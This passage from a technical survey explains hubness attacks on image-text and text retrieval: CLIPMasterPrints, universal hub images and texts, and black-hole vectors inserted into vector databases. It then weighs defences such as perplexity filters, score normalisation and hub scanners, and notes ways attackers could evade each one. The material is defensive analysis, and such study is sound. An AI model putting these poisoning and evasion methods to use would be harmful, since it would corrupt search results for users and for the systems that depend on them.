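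Other kinds of attack also transfer unreliably between encoders. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested attacks on image-text search that don't create hubs. Success varied greatly between pairs of encoders, and an attack that transferred well from one encoder to another didn't necessarily transfer well in the opposite direction. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared attacks that apply one fixed change to many inputs, and all of them became much weaker on unseen models and data sets. Tuning hub images on a larger and more varied set of encoders might help them transfer, as it did for the pixel patterns in *X-Transfer Attacks*.

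### CLIPMasterPrints

An earlier attack uses the reverse of a hub text, one fixed image that scores highly with many texts. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) named these images after synthetic "master" fingerprints that match many people's real ones.

Their search maximises the lowest score instead of the average:

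minₖ cos(g(x), f(cₖ))

Here f is the text encoder, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the chosen texts. Each step improves the image's match with whichever text currently scores lowest, so close matches with a few texts can't make up for poor matches with the rest.

Freiberger and colleagues used three methods to make images that match the titles and artists of ten famous artworks, including the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica", in OpenAI's ViT-L/14-336. The first starts from random pixels and follows the gradient freely. The second starts from an existing picture and limits the change to 15 levels. The third uses no gradients and searches the compressed image codes of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which describe each image with 7,056 numbers instead of about 339,000 colour values.

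| Image | Cosine with the ten titles |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 |
| Each real artwork, with its own title | 0.27–0.33 |
| Search without gradients | 0.32–0.38 |
| Altered picture | 0.45–0.49 |
| Free search with gradients | 0.54–0.55 |

The image from the free search scores much higher than the "Mona Lisa" does with its own title. Its ten scores are almost equal, as expected from a search that always tries to raise the lowest score. The search without gradients did worst, although it tried about 31 images in each of 18,000 rounds, or roughly 560,000 in total.

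Freiberger and colleagues then used ImageNet, which sorts photographs under 1,000 labels. Using ViT-L/14, they tuned images on 25 random labels and compared their scores with those of the real photographs for each label. Images from the two gradient methods outscored more than 99.7% of these photographs, and images from the search without gradients outscored 97.9%. On the other 975 labels, the tuned images still outscored between 74% and 89% of the photographs.

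Their explanation is that many ImageNet labels are related. In a further test, images tuned on half the terms for dogs, vegetables, motor vehicles or musical instruments scored almost as well on the other half. But 25 random labels can't be closely related to all the other 975. The images may also have moved towards the centre of the text embeddings, which would raise their scores with almost any label.

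The images from the free search are unrecognisable, and the altered pictures have visible artefacts. Freiberger and colleagues got poor results when they limited the change to 10 levels or fewer, while Zhang and colleagues did well with 8. The stricter objective may explain the difference, but the two groups also used different encoders and texts.

New images made for SigLIP and BLIP, two later kinds of image-text model, also outscored the real photographs on average. Those made for a version of CLIP with a ResNet image encoder only matched the photographs. Each image was made for one encoder, so these results help show how widespread the weakness is but don't test whether an image made for one encoder also scores highly in another.

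### Inserting vectors directly

An attacker with write access to a database can insert vectors directly, without finding a text or other input that the encoder would map to them. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes the Black-Hole Attack, which places new vectors near the centre of the stored ones and then attaches any text to them.

The attack works because the region around the centre is almost empty. Suppose the stored vectors are independent draws from one distribution, and let V be their variance summed over all dimensions. The average squared distance is V from a vector to the centre and 2V between two vectors, because their deviations from the centre are independent. With many dimensions, both distances stay close to their averages, so almost every vector is about √V from the centre and about √(2V), or 41% further, from any other vector. A vector placed at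 the centre is therefore closer to a typical stored vector than that vector's ordinary neighbours are.

The formula for the hub embedding gives the same result for cosine similarity. A vector's average cosine with the stored vectors is its cosine with the centre times ‖m‖, which is less than 1. Any vector with a positive cosine to the centre is therefore more similar to the centre than it is, on average, to the stored vectors. In three text encoders, the difference was 0.23 or 0.24.

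A large database weakens this advantage, because each query has more chances of finding an unusually close neighbour. An attacker can counter this by dividing the vectors into small clusters and using the centre of each one. In clusters of about 100 vectors, the centre was the nearest neighbour by cosine at least 74% of the time, whatever the size of the database.

With inserted vectors making up about 1% of the database, one overall centre captured about 30% of the places in the top ten. Using more than 3,000 cluster centres raised this to about 80%, according to the summary in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. Its detailed results are more mixed. These are the ranges over three text encoders, with exact search:

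| Text collection | Share of top-ten places | Queries with at least one inserted vector in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68–77% | 90–94% |
| Natural Questions | 47–58% | 70–80% |
| MS MARCO | 30–55% | 46–72% |

The 80% figure therefore describes the best cases. Inserting 1% can also mean adding many vectors. MS MARCO has about nine million texts, so the attacker would insert about 90,000 vectors, or up to 30 for each cluster. The vectors for a single cluster could then fill a page of ten results. With Contriever, one of the three encoders, inserting 0.1% captured 15% of the places on MS MARCO and 41% on HotpotQA.

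These databases and their queries are both text, which may help explain why so many vectors at one centre achieved less than one altered image did in a text-to-image search. The text databases were also far larger than the 5,000-image index.

An attacker who saw only a tenth of the stored vectors could still capture 62% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, but only 19% on MS MARCO. Someone who knows the encoder can instead embed public questions and use the centres of those embeddings, which captured more than 30% of the places on 10 of 14 text collections. On several collections this worked better than using the stored vectors, because an inserted vector needs to be close to the queries, and questions often lie in a different region from the texts that answer them.

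The main obstacle to using a raw vector is getting write access to the stored embeddings. Outsiders can't choose a vector if a service accepts texts and computes the embeddings itself. A public data set that comes with ready-made embeddings is a more realistic route, since users may load the embeddings without recomputing them. In three such data sets, the inserted vectors took up between 71% and 76% of the top-ten places.

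No one seems to have tried inserting a raw vector into a CLIP index, but the geometry suggests that it would work extremely well. In ViT-B/32, the hub embedding has an average cosine of about 0.68 with MSCOCO images, while the highest cosine between a human caption and any test image is only about 0.43. One inserted vector, with an ordinary sentence attached to it, should therefore rank first for nearly every image.

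### Comparing the four attacks

The percentages in this table come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by strength. The figures for the hub text and the hub image count first places in a search. The figure for the CLIPMasterPrint is more like a win rate, because it counts the real images that the CLIPMasterPrint outscores. The last figure counts places in the top ten.

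| Attack | Query and index | Access needed | Share captured | What a person would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hub text (ViT-B/32) | Image query, text index | Embeddings of any text and of sample images | First for 6–41% of images | Mostly nonsense words |
| One hub image (ImageBind) | Text query, image index | The encoder's gradients and 100 sample captions | First for 85% of captions | A normal picture with slight changes |
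| One CLIPMasterPrint (ViT-L/14) | Text query, image index | Gradients, or scores for very many images | Outscores 98–99.9% of real images on 25 chosen labels | An unrecognisable image, or a picture with artefacts |
| Black-hole vectors, 1% of the database | Text query, text index | Permission to add vectors, and sample vectors or queries | 30–77% of top-ten places | Possibly nothing, since any text can go with the vector |

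Even the two figures for first place are hard to compare. The hub text competed with about 25,000 captions, five of them correct for each image, while the hub image competed with 5,000 images, only one of them correct for each caption. A fairer test would use one encoder and an index with one caption per image, and search both from image to text and from text to image.

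## Can such strings be detected or neutralised?

The ViT-B/32 hub text is obvious nonsense, so a person checking an index would notice it, and several automatic checks would probably catch it. But Deguchi and colleagues tested no defences. The studies that did test defences used altered images, optimised vectors, small spelling changes or natural hubs, so their results are only indirect evidence about hub texts.

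### Filtering the text

One way to find nonsense is to measure its perplexity, which shows how unlikely a language model considers a text. For a text of n tokens,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. If every token has a probability of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. A filter discards texts above some limit, and a string in which "croc" follows "]," should be far above any sensible one.

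Deguchi and colleagues recommend filtering, but they caution that calculating perplexity for every text takes a lot of computing power, and that a strict perplexity limit would also remove useful texts that contain technical terms or newly coined words.

The extra computation needed to filter texts by perplexity seems manageable for most search indexes. Every new text already passes through the encoder, and a language model of similar size would roughly double that work. Losing useful texts is a more serious problem, because web captions are full of product codes, place names and file names, which can also have high perplexity. A search service could limit the loss by sending high-perplexity texts to a second check instead of deleting them.

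An attacker could also search only for fluent strings. Deguchi and colleagues print some of the caption-like strings from the start of their ViT-B/32 search, without their scores. The lowest label on their graph is 0.65, so the starting text probably scored about that. Assuming the usual spread of scores, a text averaging 0.65 would outscore the human caption on about 17% of MSCOCO images, compared with 78.6% for the final string. The fluent Japanese text from the COMET search also scored far below the final string.

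These fluent texts were only starting points, so a search designed for fluency might do better. It could maximise

J(w) − λ log PPL(w)

where J(w) is the average score on the tuning images and λ sets the importance of fluency. No one seems to have tried this on CLIP. In text search, according to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, an attack called CPA-RAG produces fluent texts that reliably get past perplexity and readability filters. Those texts didn't have to match thousands of unrelated photographs, though.

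Cleaning the text, for example by removing unusual symbols, takes less computation than scoring it and could change the tokens found by the search. But an attacker who knows the cleaning rules can apply them to every candidate during the search. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with images. JPEG compression, blurring and other input changes lowered ordinary top-1 accuracy by an average of 14.1%. When the attacker allowed for these changes while making the hub image, the image still ranked first for 24.6% of captions in ImageBind.

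### Checking with a second encoder

Deguchi suggests combining several models. Since each search used only one encoder, its string might do no better than an unrelated caption in another.

A program could score a text with two encoders, divide each score by that encoder's average for human captions, and average the two ratios. On MSCOCO, the ratio is 1.11 (0.842/0.759) for the ViT-B/32 string and about 0.5 for an unrelated caption. If the string scored like an unrelated caption in the second encoder, its average ratio would be about 0.8, below the 1.0 of a typical human caption.

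An attacker who knows both encoders can search for a string that scores well in both. The second encoder should therefore be private, or at least differ from the first in design and training data. Closely related encoders offer little protection, since hub images transferred well between ImageBind and the OpenCLIP model it builds on.

The main drawback of a second encoder is that a service must embed every text and query twice. It could reduce this work by using the second encoder only to re-rank the first hundred results, but a hundred copies of a hub text could take all hundred places. Re-ranking also did little against black-hole vectors, which an attacker inserts directly into a database. On three question-answering data sets, the attack succeeded for more than 80% of questions even with the longest list of candidates.

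### Removing duplicates

An attacker could get around the removal of exact duplicates by changing one token in each copy of a hub text. A filter that compares embeddings could remove these near-copies.

Removing near-duplicates would be less effective against hub texts from separate searches. The ViT-B/32 string is about 60 degrees from the hub embedding. Two strings at that angle from the hub, with nothing else in common, would have a cosine similarity of about 0.24. Two MSCOCO captions average 0.51, so any threshold low enough to remove such strings would also remove ordinary captions.

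TrustRAG divides the top ten results of each query into two clusters by similarity and discards the denser one. In tests on black-hole vectors, it flagged 73.7% of those made from the database's own contents and 58.3% of those made from outside questions. However, the vectors had filled so much of the top ten that only one to three legitimate results remained.

In an index of captions, this method could remove the correct captions and keep the hub text. The five correct captions for a photograph resemble one another, so they could form the denser cluster, which the program would discard.

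### Correcting the scores

Querybank normalisation lowers the score of any item that is close to many typical queries. It needs a bank of sample queries, which are images if the index holds texts. For an image x and a text t with cosine s(x, t), the corrected score is

exp(β s(x, t)) / Σ_b exp(β s(b, t))

where the sum runs over the K bank images closest to t, and β controls the strength of the correction. The program also lists every text that appears among the top results for at least one bank image. It corrects the scores for a query only if the query's first result is on this list.

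Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, describe a simpler correction. It subtracts the text's average similarity to the k closest images in a reference set:

s(x, t) − α · (1/k) Σ_b s(b, t)

Here α controls the strength. The method needs no training, and it improved both text-to-image and image-to-text search on MSCOCO and Flickr30k for CLIP and the four other kinds of model tested. The tests covered natural hubs but not planted ones.

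The example below applies both corrections to the skateboard photograph. The first two cosines in the top row are real, and the others are made up. The last column is for an imaginary text tuned only on skateboard photographs.

| | Hub text | Human caption | Skateboard hub text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: boys on skateboards and a bus | 0.405 | 0.317 | 0.405 |
| Bank: boy on a skateboard | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
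| Bank: bus at a stop | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Bank: kitchen | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Bank: cat | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Querybank score (β = 20, K = 4) | 0.57 | 1.26 | 1.93 |
| Nearest neighbour score (α = 1, k = 2) | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.120 |

Both corrections put the human caption above the ordinary hub text, though nearest neighbour normalisation does so only if α is greater than about 0.73. Before the correction, the hub text scores 0.088 higher than the caption, and its average score over its two closest bank images is 0.12 higher, so α must be greater than 0.088/0.12.

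The skateboard hub text still scores higher than the human caption because it is close to only one bank image, so its score drops little more than the caption's does. Adding more skateboard photographs to the bank would reduce its lead.

### Tests of score correction

Zhang and colleagues tested querybank normalisation on hub images in ImageBind, using MSCOCO captions as queries. The table shows how often the hub image ranked first or in the top ten for the queries it was meant to match.

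| Hub image | First, no correction | First, corrected | Top ten, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at all queries | 85.1% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Aimed at queries containing one word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 53.6% |
| Aimed at one cluster of similar queries | 100.0% | 95.3% | 99.0% |

The correction lowered the universal hub's median rank from 1 to 700 and raised the share of captions with the correct image in first place from 10.9% to 49.7%. Accuracy also rose slightly when no hub had been planted, from 48.4% to 49.9%, probably because the correction demoted natural hubs too.

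It barely affected hubs aimed at one cluster, and may have made them harder to notice. They ranked first for 0.1% of unrelated queries, down from 8.6%, so fewer users outside the targeted topic would see them.

Defences should affect a universal hub text much as they affect a universal hub image. The ViT-B/32 string's average cosine with MSCOCO images is 0.337, while an ordinary caption's is about 0.15. Subtracting each text's average from its scores would turn the string's typical lead of 0.033 over the correct caption into a deficit of about 0.15. This correction would probably not neutralise a hub text aimed at one topic, which might be easier for an attacker to find because it has to match a less varied set of images.

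Zhang and colleagues consider the full correction too computationally demanding for large systems that change often. The bank might need millions or billions of queries, and the program has to update its calculations whenever someone adds an item. If it updates them only occasionally, a new hub can go uncorrected until the next update. Their tests used the safer version, which updates after every addition.

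Checking one new text may not take much computation. Comparing it with a bank of a million images, using 512-dimensional embeddings, takes about half a billion multiplications, which a modern processor can do in well under a second. Keeping the bank representative could be harder. Lin and colleagues found that querybank normalisation gave limited benefit when the bank came from one video collection and the queries from a very different one.

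Using only the bank queries closest to each item made the correction more than 100 times faster. Universal hub images then came first for 3.3% of captions but still appeared in the top ten for 45.2%, so this version would be a poor choice for a program that passes ten results to a language model.

### Changing the vectors

Other corrections change the stored vectors. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* reports tests of three such methods on text embeddings from Contriever, with black-hole vectors making up about 1% of the database. Z-score normalisation standardises the numbers in the embeddings. Centring subtracts the average vector and scales the results to length 1. The third method, noHub, spreads the vectors more evenly over a sphere.

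| Method | Top-ten places held by inserted vectors | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 53–77% | – |
| Z-score normalisation | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Centring | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |

Z-score normalisation made the attack slightly stronger on all three text collections. noHub nearly eliminated the attack on one collection but made search almost useless on all of them. Centring gave the best compromise, though the loss of recall would be unacceptable in many systems.

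Centring might suit CLIP better, since it should limit hub texts while costing only a few points of recall in ordinary image-text search.

### Scanning for hubs

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free scanner that looks for items that appear in the results of too many different queries. It works with several common vector databases. The scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears in the results, giving more weight to high positions and close matches.

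If hᵢ is the resulting count for item i, the program measures how unusual it is with a score of the form

zᵢ = (hᵢ − median(h)) / MAD(h)

where MAD is the median distance of the counts from their own median. A few extreme hubs can inflate an ordinary mean and standard deviation so much that they hide themselves. Suppose seven items have counts of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 500. The last is only about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. But the median is 3 and the MAD is 1, so its score on this scale is 497.

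The program combines this score with other signs of a hub. It groups the queries by topic and calculates how evenly an item's appearances are spread across the groups:

−Σ_c p_c log p_c / log C

Here p_c is the share of the item's appearances that come from group c, and C is the number of groups. The result is 1 for an item that appears equally often in every group and 0 for one that appears in only one. Universal hubs scored 0.92 in the tests, while hubs aimed at one topic scored 0.06. The program also checks whether an item keeps appearing after small random changes to the queries, and whether it has near-duplicates.

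Habler and colleagues planted ten optimised vectors, or hubs, among about 5,000 MSCOCO images, using CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings. At an alert budget of 0.2%, a person reviews the ten items the scanner ranks as most suspicious, and nine of these were planted hubs. At 0.4%, the scanner found all ten hubs, along with ten false alarms. The results were the same on food photographs. A simpler version of the scanner in the same paper found all ten food hubs at 0.2%, so the exact recall seems to depend on the settings.

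They also scanned a million ordinary web passages to see how many false alarms to expect. Flagging the top 0.1% would give a person 1,000 passages to review, but all of these scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the earlier tests scored 13 to 17. This is encouraging, although the hubs and the web passages came from different collections.

### Would a scanner find a hub text?

A scan that used images as queries should find the ViT-B/32 string easily. In an index of 24,809 captions, the average caption appears in the first 20 results for about 0.08% of queries. The string ranks first for at least 6.3% of the images, so it would appear there at least 78 times as often as the average caption.

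The program's standard settings might miss the hub text. In their tests, Habler and colleagues used random items from the index for half the sample queries and the centres of clusters of items for the other half. In an index of captions, all of these would be text embeddings. The hub text lies outside the main cluster of texts and close to the images, so few text queries might retrieve it. The program can also use real queries when they are available, which could be essential for detecting a hub text.

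Tests on black-hole vectors show how much the choice of queries matters. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes a scanner that uses a small sample of the stored vectors as queries. The scanner counts how often each vector appears in the results and removes any with more than twice the median count, calculated only from vectors that appear at least once. The table shows the share of top-ten places held by malicious vectors before and after this scan.

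| Text collection | Attack built from stored vectors | Attack built from outside questions |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% → 7.1% | 93.4% → 91.9% |
| MS MARCO | 54.9% → 1.5% | 39.0% → 17.4% |
| Natural Questions | 52.9% → 1.6% | 81.5% → 68.1% |

The scan takes only seconds with an approximate index, and recall at 10 stayed above 94% in the first of the two attacks. But it largely failed in the second, where the attacker used outside questions, because those lie in a different region from the stored texts. Another filter, SeCon-RAG, flags vectors that are too close to the centres of clusters in the database. On HotpotQA, it caught 98.3% of the malicious vectors in the first attack but only 13.5% in the second.

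A hub text is more like the second case, since it is aimed at the centre of the queries, not of the stored texts. Scanning with samples of real queries may be the remedy in both cases.

Copies can also weaken a scan. If a hub text has a thousand copies and the program breaks ties at random, each copy appears in only one-fiftieth of the searches where copies fill the first 20 places. Removing duplicates before the scan would restore the full count.

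Hubs aimed at one topic are a problem for scanners as well as for score correction. Habler and colleagues planted ten of these among 15 harmless items that matched queries on every topic. With a budget of ten alerts, the scan flagged ten harmless items and none of the hubs. A scan using only queries on the targeted topic found all ten hubs, but a defender who doesn't know the topic would have to repeat the scan for many topics. Habler and colleagues didn't test hubs designed to avoid their scanner.

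### Training against natural hubs

Instead of correcting scores after training, Lin and colleagues fine-tune CLIP to produce fewer natural hubs. Their method, NeighborRetr, estimates how central each item y is by averaging its similarity to recent examples of the other kind of input. It then subtracts this centrality, C(y), from the item's similarity to a query x:

s̃(x, y) = s(x, y) − C(y)

Items that still score well are probably relevant neighbours, so training moves them closer to the query than items that are merely central. Another term in the loss favours retrieving every item equally often.

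On a text-to-video search benchmark, NeighborRetr's retrieval counts had a skewness of 3.20, compared with 5.97 for a similar model without these additions. Accuracy didn't drop, and NeighborRetr ranked the correct video first for 49.5% of queries, slightly more than the other methods compared.

Fine-tuning with a loss that reduces the centrality of items in the training data probably offers little protection against a hub text, because a string such as "today color photo __: dishstaged mms" isn't among those items. Fine-tuning might still make the whole space less favourable to hubs, but testing that would require a new search on the fine-tuned model.

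Developers could add known hub texts to the training data as wrong answers. However, each search by Deguchi and colleagues takes hours on eight GPUs, and after one string is removed, the next search may find another. A faster search would make it practical to find and add new hub texts many times during training.

### Training against small edits

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP text encoders to ignore small spelling changes. Their method, LEAF, takes a text S and looks for an edited version S′ whose embedding moves as far as possible from the original. It then adjusts the new encoder f to reduce

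‖f_CLIP(S) − f(S′)‖²

where f_CLIP is the original encoder. To find a harmful edit quickly, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, chooses the position where it does the most damage, and tries 50 random characters there.

When classifying news articles by topic while an attacker changed one character, accuracy rose from 44.5% to 63.3%. In image search with two changed characters in the query, a version of ViT-L/14 with robust text and image encoders found the correct image first 40.2% of the time, compared with 30.7% for the original. On unedited queries, its accuracy was only 0.4 points lower than the original's, while the larger ViT-g/14 lost 4.7 points.

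An encoder that is robust to small edits gives a text nearly the same embedding after a spelling change. But an attacker writing a hub text is free to choose every token, rather than slightly altering a caption. Assuming an alphabet of 100 characters, a 50-character caption has roughly 10,000 versions that differ by one edit. LEAF trained on 80,000 texts, so even trying every edit would have covered fewer than a billion strings, out of about 10¹⁰⁸ possible strings of 23 tokens.

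LEAF's training target is also wrong for neutralising hub texts, because it keeps each text close to its original CLIP embedding. Including a hub text in the training data would therefore teach the new encoder to keep it near the images. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also didn't study whole-token changes, the kind beam local search makes, because these often alter a text's meaning.

LEAF could even make the search easier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues used PEZ, the gradient-guided prompt search, to try to reconstruct captions from their embeddings. For ViT-L/14, it recovered 38.9% of tokens with the original encoder and 52.0% with the robust one. Turning the hub embedding into text is a similar task, although that embedding comes from images. The LEAF encoders are public, so anyone with enough computing power could run the hub text search on them and compare the results with those for the original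 models.
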